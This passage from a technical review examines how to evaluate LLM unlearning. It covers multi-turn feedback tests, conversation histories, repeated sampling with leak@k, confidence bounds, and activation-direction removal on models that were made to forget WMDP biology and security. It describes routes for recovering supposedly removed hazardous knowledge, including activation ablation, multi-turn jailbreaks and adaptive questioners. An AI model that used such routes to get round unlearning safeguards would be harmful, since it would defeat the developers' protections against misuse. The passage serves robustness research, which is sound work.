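The original models knew less about computer security, so a second turn could recover less. The results, again in percent, include how often each model changed a wrong answer after being told it was wrong.

| Model | First answer | Wrong answers changed | After "wrong" | Chance after "wrong" | Misses corrected, first choice barred | After "reconsider" |
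|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 40.7 | 99.8 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Llama, GA | 24.8 | 8.8 | 30.9 | 27.0 | 52.4 | 27.6 |
| Llama, NPO | 26.9 | 97.3 | 56.3 | 50.6 | 41.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama, RMU | 28.2 | 24.6 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 28.3 |
| Zephyr, original | 44.0 | 97.1 | 63.3 | 62.2 | 36.1 | 37.0 |
| Zephyr, GA | 26.6 | 82.3 | 52.9 | 46.7 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 26.6 | 79.9 | 51.4 | 46.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 |
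| Zephyr, RMU | 31.1 | 41.5 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 33.1 | 31.4 |

After being told their answer was wrong, GA and NPO models again scored above chance, but only by 4 to 6 points, and RMU models again scored at chance. Asking Zephyr to reconsider had almost no effect.

Llama-GA's results are the most informative in the table. The model repeated its first answer more than 90% of the time after the evaluator rejected it, and its score of 30.9% would suggest reasonably good forgetting. When it was barred from repeating that answer, it corrected 52.4% of its misses, more than any other model in the table. The test without the bar almost never revealed that its next choice was usually correct.

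This 52.4% is higher than the roughly 49% that the imaginary model with all of the original Llama's knowledge would reach here. That calculation is therefore only a rough guide, perhaps because the original Llama's direct score understates its knowledge.

Guessing may also correct more than the assumed third of the misses. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at why some WMDP computer security questions were easy to recover in a Llama model. On the 21 questions where an attack raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% on seven others. These samples are small, but a model that favours long, specific options could beat one in three without knowing any of the facts. Pan and Wang had no retrained reference model with which to measure by how much.

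Llama-GA's tendency to keep its answers matters for interpreting their test of stronger unlearning. When they raised the learning rate and repeated the three second turns, second-turn accuracy fell for GA and NPO on both models. The share of answers that the models changed after "wrong" or "reconsider" also approached zero, so the lower accuracy may not mean that stronger unlearning forgets more thoroughly.

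A model that never changes its answer gets the same score twice, so neither of these tests can show recovery, however much knowledge it has kept. This rigidity doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there, though Pan and Wang conclude that stronger unlearning makes models rigid instead of erasing more knowledge. Only the test that bars the model's first choice can help show whether the knowledge remains. If a rigid model still corrects half its misses on that test, as Llama-GA did on computer security, it has kept a good deal of the knowledge. A model that corrects a third has either lost the knowledge or become too damaged to use it.

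### Forgetting or general damage

The Llama models made to unlearn biology with GA and NPO had also dropped to near chance on MMLU, and the Zephyr versions fell from 55% to 23–25%. Unlearning computer security did similar damage, and no GA or NPO model scored above 33%. Zephyr-RMU, like Llama-RMU, lost only a point or two.

The second turn may therefore be repairing a general failure to answer questions, with biology improving along with everything else.

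Other studies report this kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues observed a catastrophic collapse in which even the quality of the forgetting improved only briefly. In *RA²* (2026), unlearned models had to write out the answers to MMLU questions instead of choosing letters, and the GA models' outputs were degenerate throughout the evaluation.

Some of the biology must have survived the general damage, because a model with no relevant knowledge couldn't correct 67.5% of its misses on the second turn unless the questions gave away most of their answers. But it may have survived because the training broke the model's way of answering and barely affected its knowledge of biology. That would be a weaker finding than Pan and Wang's conclusion that models that appear to have forgotten can recover through conversation, since a developer would already have known from MMLU scores of 25% that something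 was wrong.

### Did the models always pick the same letter?

A model can fail every subject at once by giving the same letter regardless of the question. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a clear case in a model damaged by compression, not unlearning. The model scored 22.97% on MMLU and chose A for 13,852 of the 14,042 questions. According to *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), A is the correct answer to 22.9% of MMLU questions, so always answering A would give almost exactly the same score.

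Pan and Wang don't report letter counts, but some of their scores are suspiciously identical. Of the six Zephyr models they unlearned on computer security with GA and NPO, five scored exactly 26.57% on the first turn. All three Llama models unlearned with versions of NPO scored exactly 26.93%. Models with different training would be unlikely to get the same number of questions right if their answers depended on the content of the options. If they all chose the same letter nearly every time, they would score that letter's share of the answer key. The Zephyr-GA model from this group also scored 22.95% on MMLU, which is again about the share of A.

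Gu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they also unlearned Zephyr-7B and a Llama-3-8B model on WMDP biology. They added a fifth option, E, which read "I don't know". GA-type and NPO models chose E very often, and they chose it about as often when the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant remark about the weather in California. Choosing "I don't know" therefore may not have been an honest admission of ignorance.

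Gu and colleagues then shuffled the options. NPO's rate of choosing "I don't know" fell to 19.2% and its rate of choosing the irrelevant remark to 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. These models had been choosing options by their position rather than their meaning. They also found that GA and NPO concentrated nearly all the probability for the first token on a few tokens, some of them rare or irrelevant.

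Scoring the words of each option instead of its letter can give different results. *Leak@k* (2025) did this with a fifth option that apologised for not knowing the answer. This option scored highest on 12.4% of biology questions for the original model, 62.5% for the RMU model and 94.2% for the NPO model. The apology was presumably the only option without technical content, so it may have scored highest for the NPO model just because unlearning had made technical text improbable. The paper also notes that the NPO model often produced gibberish on these questions.

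A preference for one letter would explain much of what happened in the second turn. Suppose a damaged model answers B to everything. Telling it that B is wrong, or ignoring B when evaluating it, reveals its preferences among the other answers. Telling it to "reconsider" does not rule out B, which would fit Zephyr-NPO changing only 1.2% of its biology answers.

It can't explain the high second-turn scores by itself, though. A model that always answered one letter first and another letter second would score the combined share of those two letters in the answer key. On MMLU, the two most common letters account for 52.4% of the correct answers. If WMDP's key is similarly balanced, such a model could not score 69.7% or 72.0%, so the GA and NPO models must have been using the content of the options by their second answer, even if they ignored it in their first.

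### The missing control

Pan and Wang never ran the second turns on MMLU, which would show whether the "wrong" message specifically brings back the unlearned subject or helps the damaged models with every subject. If Llama-GA corrected about as many of its wrong MMLU answers as the original model's general knowledge would allow, the message would be repairing general damage. If MMLU stayed near chance while biology rose to 59%, the effect would be specific to the unlearned material. Several of the damaged models also improved on MMLU after an earlier conversation, which hints at general repair.

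The same control would help with RMU. Llama-RMU changed only 17.6% of its wrong biology answers after the "wrong" message, whereas the original model changed 99.8%. Pan and Wang think the RMU model may be rigid only within the forgotten subject. If it revised its MMLU answers normally, they would be right, and a low revision rate would reveal which subject the developer had tried to remove.

An evaluator could also check for the letter problem before sending a second message. Counting how often the model chooses each letter takes no extra runs. Shuffling the options shows whether its choices follow the content, and scoring the option text is another check. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage in several answer formats side by side, and *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice tests can hide how an unlearned model behaves when it writes freely. Pan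 and Wang acknowledge that they tested only multiple choice.

The second turns recovered almost nothing from the RMU models, but the models may still have had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP biology. After a little further training on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the weights.

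For GA and NPO, the cleanest experiment would use models that score poorly on the forgotten subject and well on everything else. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports one such model, trained using NPO with a KL penalty, that averaged 27.2% on WMDP biology and computer security but still scored 55.8% on MMLU. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), most of the unlearning methods left MMLU within two points of the original on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights, though these models may not have been trained to forget anything as broad as biology. If telling a model like the NPO one that its answer is wrong raised its biology score well above chance, general damage would no longer be a plausible explanation.

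## Asking after an earlier conversation

People often ask a chatbot a question after it has already answered several others. In the second half of their study, Pan and Wang tested their unlearned models this way. Each model answered five questions, received feedback on every answer, and then answered a sixth question, which was the only one that counted.

A simple program played the user. It confirmed correct answers, and when an answer was wrong it said so and gave the right one. The sixth question was always multiple choice, and the letter with the highest score again counted as the model's answer. Unlike the "wrong" message, the feedback on earlier answers doesn't rule out any option in the scored question, so a model that guesses still gets about 25%.

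### Four dialogue histories

The five earlier questions were about either the subject the model had unlearned or sociology, and they were either multiple choice or open-ended. Suppose the scored question is which house Draco Malfoy belongs to, with four options. The earlier conversations would then look like this.

| History in the biology test | Equivalent earlier question | Shared with the scored question |
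|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | Who teaches Potions? (four options) | Subject and format |
| Biology, open | Who teaches Potions? | Subject |
| Sociology, multiple choice | How many US senators are there? (four options) | Format |
| Sociology, open | How many US senators are there? | Neither |

If talking about biology reactivates unlearned biology knowledge, both biology histories should raise the score, whereas if the gain comes mainly from practice with the format, both multiple-choice histories should raise it. The open sociology questions share neither the subject nor the format, so they measure the effect of having any earlier conversation.

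Pan and Wang made the open questions by deleting the options from the multiple-choice ones, so both formats cover the same facts. But a question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without its options, so some of the open conversations may have been odd.

These are the biology scores, in percent.

| Model | No history | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, open | Sociology, multiple choice | Sociology, open |
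|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama, GA | 25.1 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama, GA+KL | 26.5 | 31.0 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama, NPO+KL | 25.8 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 33.4 | 30.6 |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.5 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Zephyr, GA | 25.1 | 33.6 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 25.5 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 24.6 | 24.7 |
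| Zephyr, NPO+KL | 25.0 | 35.0 | 24.8 | 26.1 | 24.7 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 29.9 | 30.0 |

Llama-NPO+KL scored 5 to 8 points higher after each of the four histories. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The model scored highest after multiple-choice questions about sociology, which are unrelated to what it unlearned.

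Recovery in the Zephyr models depended much more on format. Zephyr-NPO+KL reached 35.0% after multiple-choice biology questions but stayed near 25% after open questions on either subject. Pan and Wang conclude that a shared format is the main cause of recovery in Zephyr and that a shared subject adds to it.

A score that stays near 25% here doesn't show that the model has forgotten. Llama-GA never scored above 26.2% in this test, but it scored 41.5% when Pan and Wang asked it to reconsider its answers.

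Many of the flat Zephyr scores are also identical. The six Zephyr models unlearned with versions of GA and NPO produced twelve scores after open questions, and half of them are 24.67%. As in the second-turn tests, these models were probably giving the same letter every time. A multiple-choice history contains several different letters, which may be enough to stop the repetition.

### Is the gain specific to biology?

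The original Llama model gained up to 6.6 points from the same conversations, although it had no unlearned knowledge to recover. Pan and Wang also put the conversation histories before MMLU questions, which they did not do in their test of second turns. The next table gives the gains in percentage points.

| History | Original Llama, biology | Original Llama, MMLU | Llama-NPO+KL, biology | Llama-NPO+KL, MMLU |
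|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 6.6 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Biology, open | 5.8 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Sociology, multiple choice | 1.7 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Sociology, open | 3.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 6.8 |

After biology conversations, the unlearned model gained only slightly more than the original on either test. After sociology conversations, it gained clearly more than the original on biology, but its MMLU score rose even more. Both patterns suggest the conversations mostly helped a damaged model answer questions in general.

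Another way to check this is to compare the shares of lost accuracy that came back. Unlearning had lowered Llama-NPO+KL's accuracy by about 42 points on biology and 29 on MMLU. The multiple-choice biology history restored about 17% of each loss. If the conversation had specifically reactivated biology, it should have restored a larger share of the biology loss.

The computer security results support the same conclusion. Llama-NPO's MMLU score rose from 28.0% to 40.9% after multiple-choice sociology questions, while its security score rose only from 27.1% to 31.1%. For Llama-NPO+KL, sociology questions raised the security score by 4.1 points, and security questions raised it by 1.6.

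Zephyr-NPO+KL is the best candidate for an effect specific to biology. Multiple-choice biology questions raised its biology score by 10.1 points and its MMLU score by 4.7. But they also raised the original Zephyr's scores, by 3.8 points on biology and 0.6 on MMLU. Subtracting the original's gains leaves 6.3 points for biology and 4.1 for MMLU. The difference of 2.2 points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.7 if the scores are independent.

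A general repair can still expose surviving knowledge. The repaired model's correct answers could come from biology knowledge that remained in the weights, or from better use of hints in the answer options. Without a retrained model for comparison, Pan and Wang's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The gains on biology and MMLU both shrank when they unlearned more strongly, which they again attribute to rigidity.

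### Fixed examples in place of a conversation

In a live conversation, the model reads its own earlier mistakes along with the corrections. Pan and Wang also tried putting the same five examples before every scored question, each a question followed directly by its correct answer. Here are the biology scores for the two NPO+KL models.

| Subject and format | Llama, live | Llama, fixed | Zephyr, live | Zephyr, fixed |
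|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 33.0 | 37.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| Biology, open | 32.4 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Sociology, multiple choice | 33.4 | 33.6 | 26.1 | 27.1 |
| Sociology, open | 30.6 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 24.7 |

The effect of fixed examples depends more on their format. For Llama, five multiple-choice biology examples did better than a live conversation, but open ones hardly helped. Fixed multiple-choice examples also produced the largest biology gain in either version of the test, 13.0 points, raising the score of the Zephyr model unlearned with NPO and ordinary training on the retain set from 24.9% to 37.9%.

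It's hard to say what causes the difference between live and fixed histories, because they differ in more than who writes the answers. The fixed version has no feedback messages, and its five examples might be unusually helpful or unhelpful. Repeating the test with several sets of five would show how much the choice of examples matters.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) also tested fixed examples, in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, and mostly found no recovery. They used Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B models unlearned on WMDP with five methods, including NPO and RMU. Their Llama model unlearned with NPO scored 49.0% on MMLU, having kept much more of its general ability than Pan and Wang's. After question-and-answer examples, its biology score fell from 29.5% to between 24.7% and 26.5%.

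Several of the other models scored exactly 24.67%, a figure that recurs in Pan and Wang's results. The examples had probably made these models answer every question with the same letter, in which case the test couldn't detect any knowledge they still had. When Diamant and colleagues instead put a string found by automated search before the questions, the Llama-NPO model scored 54.2%, though such strings can also supply answers themselves.

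The exception was a Zephyr model unlearned with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains a model to avoid words that signal expertise in the chosen subject. Without examples, it scored 26.6% on biology, compared with 65.9% for the original Zephyr. Its score rose to 39.7% after examples from the WMDP biology test, to 47.1% after safe expert-level questions on neighbouring topics, and to 55.8% after ordinary school and college biology questions. Examples closer to the unlearned material helped less.

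The same examples restored knowledge that ELM was not meant to remove. The model's score on the safe neighbouring questions rose from 28% to 77% after WMDP examples and to 93% after examples of the same safe kind. Much of the rise in its WMDP score may therefore also come from a general repair of the model.

### RMU models break down when the subject comes up

Asking Pan and Wang's RMU models biology questions earlier in the conversation did not raise their scores, whether the questions were multiple choice or open. Pan and Wang write that such conversations "further strengthened" the forgetting, but the MMLU results suggest that the conversations made the models perform worse in general. After five biology questions of either kind, Llama-RMU's MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0%, and Zephyr-RMU's fell from 54.3% to about 25%.

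Llama-RMU scored exactly 22.95% on MMLU after both formats, and also when the conversation was about computer security. Since A is the correct answer to 22.9% of MMLU questions, the model was probably answering A every time. It again scored 24.67% on biology after both biology histories. A model in this state can't show knowledge of any subject, so its low biology score is little evidence of what it has forgotten.

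The sociology histories are a fairer test because the model still works after them. With these histories, Llama-RMU scored about 61% on MMLU, close to the original model's 62.5%, but only 28.0% to 28.6% on biology. In this case, the earlier conversation improved the model's general performance but had almost no effect on its biology score.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* explains the breakdown by comparing unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. RMU trains the model to associate words from the forget set with a random vector. When one of those words later appears in a harmless question, it can disturb the answer. The paper models the disturbance as small random noise in the activations, with variance $\eta$ in each coordinate, and derives the resulting change in the model's output:

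$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta\, J^\top J)$$

Here $J$ measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the activations. The output becomes less reliable when the noise is larger or the model is more sensitive to it. The paper's remedy is to add random noise to the activations on retain-set text during training, so the model learns to answer correctly despite it.

Five biology questions contain many trigger words, which fits the collapse on MMLU. But small random noise should cause scattered errors, not the same letter thousands of times. RMU's use of a single fixed vector may explain that better. If every trigger word pushes the activations toward that vector, the model could end up in much the same state whatever the final question is.

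### Removing the disturbance from the activations

A biology question contains trigger words of its own, so no conversation beforehand can keep them away from an RMU model. An evaluator with access to the model's activations can try to undo the disturbance directly. Arditi and Chughtai did this in 2024, in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They ran forget-set text through the original model and the unlearned one and took the average difference between their activations. With this difference scaled to a vector $\hat{d}$ of length 1, the procedure removes its component from each activation $a$:

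$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

Everything else in the activation stays the same. Arditi and Chughtai describe RMU as flooding the activations with "junk", and found that clearing it restored much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge. They conclude that RMU also has a deeper effect that keeps some knowledge inaccessible even without the junk. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* also reports that removing particular directions from the activations of RMU models recovered most of their hazardous capabilities.

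A later replication used an RMU model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same base model that Pan and Wang used. Removing the direction raised the model's WMDP biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%. The original model scored 73.2% on that version of the test, so this recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. MMLU scores stayed flat, which rules out a general improvement in the model as the explanation, and removing random directions had no comparable effect.

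Some of the recovered answers may still have been lucky guesses. In a small sample of answers that became correct after an intervention, the model's written explanation supported the correct option only 40% of the time. A conversation can also fail to recover anything from an RMU model that still has much of the knowledge in its weights.

### Restoring a fact or supplying it

A conversation can also give the model facts it no longer has. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to avoid this in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, where they tested the released WHP model. In a test they called in-context relearning, they put either the first few lines of the first Harry Potter book or a summary of the series into the prompt, then asked the model to complete sentences about the characters.

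Without the added text, the WHP model scored about 0.09 for familiarity with the books, 77% below the original Llama-2. Its score rose with either kind of text, and the percentage gap shrank when both models received the same text.

Lynch and colleagues tried to write summaries that left out the answers, so that any gain would come from the model's own memory. But the short summary names Ron, Hermione, Hogwarts and Voldemort, and the long one adds Dumbledore and Muggles. If the model mentions Dumbledore in a completion, it may have copied the name from the summary. The scorer ignores names already in the prompt, but it apparently receives only the sentence to be completed, not the summary. Comparing the unlearned model with the original only reduces this problem, because a model that has lost the names can gain more from having them in the summary. An evaluator could avoid the problem by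 counting only facts that the summary doesn't contain.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines in-context relearning more loosely, as a test whose prompt includes knowledge related to the forget set, such as a book summary. This definition doesn't require the evaluator to leave out the answers. The survey also mentions the opposite reaction, in which a model avoids the forgotten subject even when the prompt brings it up.

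Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, consider what happens when someone supplies the knowledge on purpose. Suppose a model has perfectly unlearned what a tiger is but still knows about cats, stripes and large animals. A user can define a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can then answer questions about tigers. The developer can't prevent this by removing stripes and size as well, because the model needs them to understand zebras. In their notation,

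$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one, and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden questions. With the right text in the prompt, the unlearned model answers much as the original did.

This works just as well on a retrained reference model, so it doesn't show whether unlearning failed. Shumailov and colleagues use the example to argue that a developer who wants to stop a model from helping with a forbidden task must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. They don't measure how often the problem occurs.

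Giving the same text to a retrained reference shows how much of a gain comes from the text itself. Pan and Wang's conversation histories probably contribute very little, since the feedback in them reveals the answers to only five questions.

An assistant can also look up facts that are not in the prompt. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) studies a system that can answer from its weights, from a stored memory of earlier sessions, or from a search of author profiles. The paper defines unlearning as making the target knowledge harder to recover through every route inside a declared boundary, while limiting the loss of other abilities. Someone who wants to know only what remains in the weights should therefore turn off memory and search before asking.

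### Questioners that adapt to the answers

The program in Pan and Wang's test corrects mistakes but, unlike a person, never follows up on a promising reply. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 paper that Pan and Wang cite, reports that human testers recovered hazardous knowledge from unlearned models over several turns.

Diamant and colleagues automated part of this with a second language model that adjusts its messages to the replies it gets. The ELM version of Zephyr rose from 26.6% to 54.1% on biology, which is no better than it did after plain examples of school and college biology. The other nine models scored lower than they had on the direct questions. Some scored at or just above 24.67%, which again suggests that they chose the same letter for nearly every question. The researchers also tried another automated method but dropped it because its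 prompts often contained clues or partial answers.

Their final measure was still multiple choice. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), the unlearned models instead write free answers, which a judge model scores from 0 to 10. The researchers used these scores to train a question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew poor answers. They were looking for knowledge that unlearning had destroyed by accident, rather than knowledge it had failed to remove.

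No published automated test seems to both adapt its questions and ask for open answers about forgotten facts. The same training method could produce such a test by rewarding questions that draw correct answers. The judge would need an answer key that the question writer couldn't see.

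## Why one answer to one question understates leakage

Most of the tests described so far score one answer to each prompt. But a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write, and greedy decoding outputs only the most likely token at each step. Chatbots normally pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

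Partway through Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning, for example, greedy decoding no longer continued "Harry Potter studies" with "magic", but the model still assigned that word a probability of 18%. Someone who sampled ten continuations would have an 86% chance of seeing it at least once.

### From one answer to many

Suppose a fact appears in a sampled answer with probability $p$. One answer misses it with probability $1-p$. If the answers are independent, $k$ of them all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that it appears at least once is

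$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 2\%$, the chance that the fact appears at least once is 2% for one answer, about 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. An evaluator who samples one answer will almost always record the fact as forgotten, while a user who keeps asking will probably see it.

The formula applies to one fact at a time, and putting an average into it gives the wrong result. If half the facts have a 4% chance of appearing in each answer and the other half have no chance, the average is still 2%. Within 50 answers, 87% of the first half will appear and none of the second, so only about 44% of all the facts will appear, rather than the 64% the formula gives for the average. Even unlimited sampling would reveal no more than half the facts. The evaluator therefore has to sample several answers to each question and count each fact separately.

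### Measuring leakage over many answers

*Leak@k* turns this into a measure for real models. Each answer gets a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten fact it reveals, and the measure is the expected highest score among $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big]$$

When the scorer only says yes or no, this is the chance of at least one leak. The simplest estimate is to draw $k$ answers and keep the highest score. The researchers instead draw $n = 200$ answers and average over every possible selection of $k$ from them. If $c$ of the 200 leak, the estimate is

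$$\widehat{P}_k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of selections that contain no leaking answer. If 4 of the 200 answers leak, the estimate for $k = 50$ is 69%. Both methods are correct on average, but the second uses all the answers and so varies less. Putting 4/200 into the earlier formula would give 64%, but this shortcut underestimates on average.

For TOFU, the researchers asked a Llama model with one billion weights the 400 questions about the 20 authors it was meant to forget. A small language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one leak.

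| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| Retrained reference | 16.9 | 38.0 | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 57.0 | 72.5 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 43.7 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 60.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and LoUK is designed to change few weights. RULE, the paper's own method, samples answers from the unlearned model, adds the leaking answers to the forget set, and trains again.

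The NPO row shows that some questions leak almost immediately while others hardly ever do. If every question leaked 20.6% of the time, eight answers would include a leak for 84% of questions, but the actual figure is 47.6%.

Average leakage also doesn't show how results change on individual questions. The NPO model leaked on 19.0% of questions with greedy output and in 20.5% of sampled answers. These averages are close because two opposite shifts nearly cancelled. Sampling raised the leakage rate from 0% to 10.7% on the questions the model seemed to have forgotten under greedy output, and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% on the rest.

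These results depend on two sampling settings. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens, and at zero the model is greedy, meaning it always picks the most likely token. Top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. The table uses a temperature of 1 and no top-p limit. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more answers, even at a temperature of 1. At that setting, the model can choose only the most likely token whenever that token's probability is at least 20%, so most of its answers are close to greedy.

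Without such a limit, one unlikely token can lead to the rest of an answer. The researchers asked an unlearned model what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland, and a few of its 500 answers gave the correct £45.50. The probability of "4" after the pound sign was only 18%, but it rose to as much as 86% for later characters.

### Guesses accumulate too

The retrained reference model never saw the 20 authors, yet with 128 tries at each question, it gave at least one apparently correct answer to 62.2% of them. Most of the NPO model's 74.5% is therefore not evidence that knowledge survived unlearning.

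The paper's printed examples from MUSE-News, a set of questions about BBC articles, illustrate the problem. One question asks which number replaced 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. The retrained model got the answer, 669, within 64 tries. Within 128, it also got the size of a data theft (100 gigabytes) and the number of job cuts at Vodafone (11,000). All three are plausible numbers that a model can eventually hit by chance.

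So the reference model should get as many tries as the unlearned model. On TOFU, NPO's lead over the reference was 10.7 points with greedy output, 12.1 with 32 sampled answers and 12.3 with 128. By this comparison, repeated sampling uncovered very little that greedy output had missed.

But subtraction is too strict when $k$ is large. Questions the reference guesses correctly can't be used to detect surviving knowledge, and their number grows with every try. Of the questions the reference missed, the NPO model must have answered at least 12% with greedy output, 25% with 32 samples and 33% with 128. Repeated sampling did find hidden knowledge, but the raw scores greatly overstate how much.

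*Leak@k* concludes that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The rising numbers in its table are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because BLUR-NPO and LoUK stay below the retrained reference at every $k$.

RULE is so far below the reference that it raises a different concern. A model that has simply forgotten should sometimes guess correctly, but the RULE model almost never does. If a question has only a few plausible answers and the model never gives one of them, that answer may be the correct one.

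Scoring errors accumulate the same way guesses do. If a scorer wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, and these errors are independent, a model that never gives the right answer will still appear to leak on 72% of questions after 128 tries. Some of the reference's 62.2% may come from such errors.

Four-option questions are especially unsuitable when a model gets many tries. A model that picks letters at random finds the correct one 76% of the time within five tries and 94% within ten. If a model always gives the same letter, its score stays the same however many tries it gets. The paper's NPO model stayed at 26% on WMDP biology regardless of $k$, which shows that sampling didn't change its choices but is little evidence of what it knows.

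### What a clean sample rules out

An evaluator who sees no leak in a large sample still can't conclude that the probability is zero. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore calculate an upper limit on it. If $c$ of $n$ answers leak, the limit is

$$p_{\max} = B(1-\alpha;\; c+1,\; n-c)$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the true probability is below the limit with 99% confidence. When no answer leaks, the formula reduces to $1-\alpha^{1/n}$.

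They sampled 1,024 answers per question. If none leaks, the 99% upper confidence limit on the chance that a single answer leaks is 0.45%. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is still 36%. With only 200 clean answers, the limit rises to 2.3% and the chance of a leak in 100 answers to 90%. To show with 99% confidence that this chance is below 5%, an evaluator would need about 9,000 clean answers to each question.

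Scholten and colleagues applied this limit to the released WHP model and counted an answer as a leak if it contained a relevant keyword. The model appeared to have forgotten everything when judged by its greedy output, but the limit was above 10% for 38% of questions. With 1,024 answers, the limit can only be that high if at least about 8% of them leaked, so its built-in caution doesn't explain the result. Lucky guesses and general knowledge of the series could explain part of it, since there was no retrained model for comparison.

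For scores between 0 and 1, they calculate an upper limit on the probability that an answer reveals more than a chosen amount. The limit is the observed share of such answers plus a fixed margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$, or 4.7 points with 1,024 answers. A sample with no such answers therefore gives a looser limit than it would with yes-or-no scoring. For quick checks during development, they suggest using the average score plus two standard deviations, which gives no guarantee.

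As a remedy, they propose training an NPO model to put nearly all its probability on a few answers to forget-set questions. This makes leaks rarer if the favoured answers are wrong, but a model that gives the same answer every time can still have the knowledge. In *Leak@k*'s tests, a version of this method leaked on 76.4% of questions after 128 answers to each, slightly more than plain NPO.

Even a probability of exactly zero wouldn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's last step turns activations into a score for each token. If a change in the activations raises every score equally, the probabilities stay the same, so sampling can't detect the change.

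They trained small decoders to read answers from the activations of unlearned models. When asked the year of Elton John's stag party, an NPO model answered 2004, but the decoder for that model gave the correct answer, 2005. A year is easy to guess, so this example alone is weak evidence, but they report substantial recovery across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Their own method, which trains the model against such decoders, reduced leak@64 on TOFU by 82.7%.

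### Several wordings of the same question

A private fact is exposed if any permitted way of asking brings it out, even if most fail. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) applies this standard by requiring that a fact stay inaccessible across different chains of reasoning and recovery methods.

Average recall per wording doesn't show how many facts meet this standard. Suppose an evaluator tries four wordings on 100 facts and each recovers 10. The average is 10%, but the share of facts recovered by at least one wording could be anywhere from 10%, if all four recover the same facts, to 40%, if no two recover the same fact. To find the actual share, the evaluator needs a record of which facts each wording recovered.

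*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that reworded questions rarely recover forgotten knowledge. In its multilingual tests, average forget-set scores for the original questions and their variants differed by only −3.7 to +1.6 points. This is good evidence that rewording gave no general advantage, but weaker evidence about individual facts, because a variant can recover some facts while losing others.

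The same benchmark also required models to answer in a different language from the question, and average overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.066 to 0.024 in one setting. Including these attempts in an overall average would make the model seem to have forgotten more, even though giving people another way to ask can't make any fact harder to reach.

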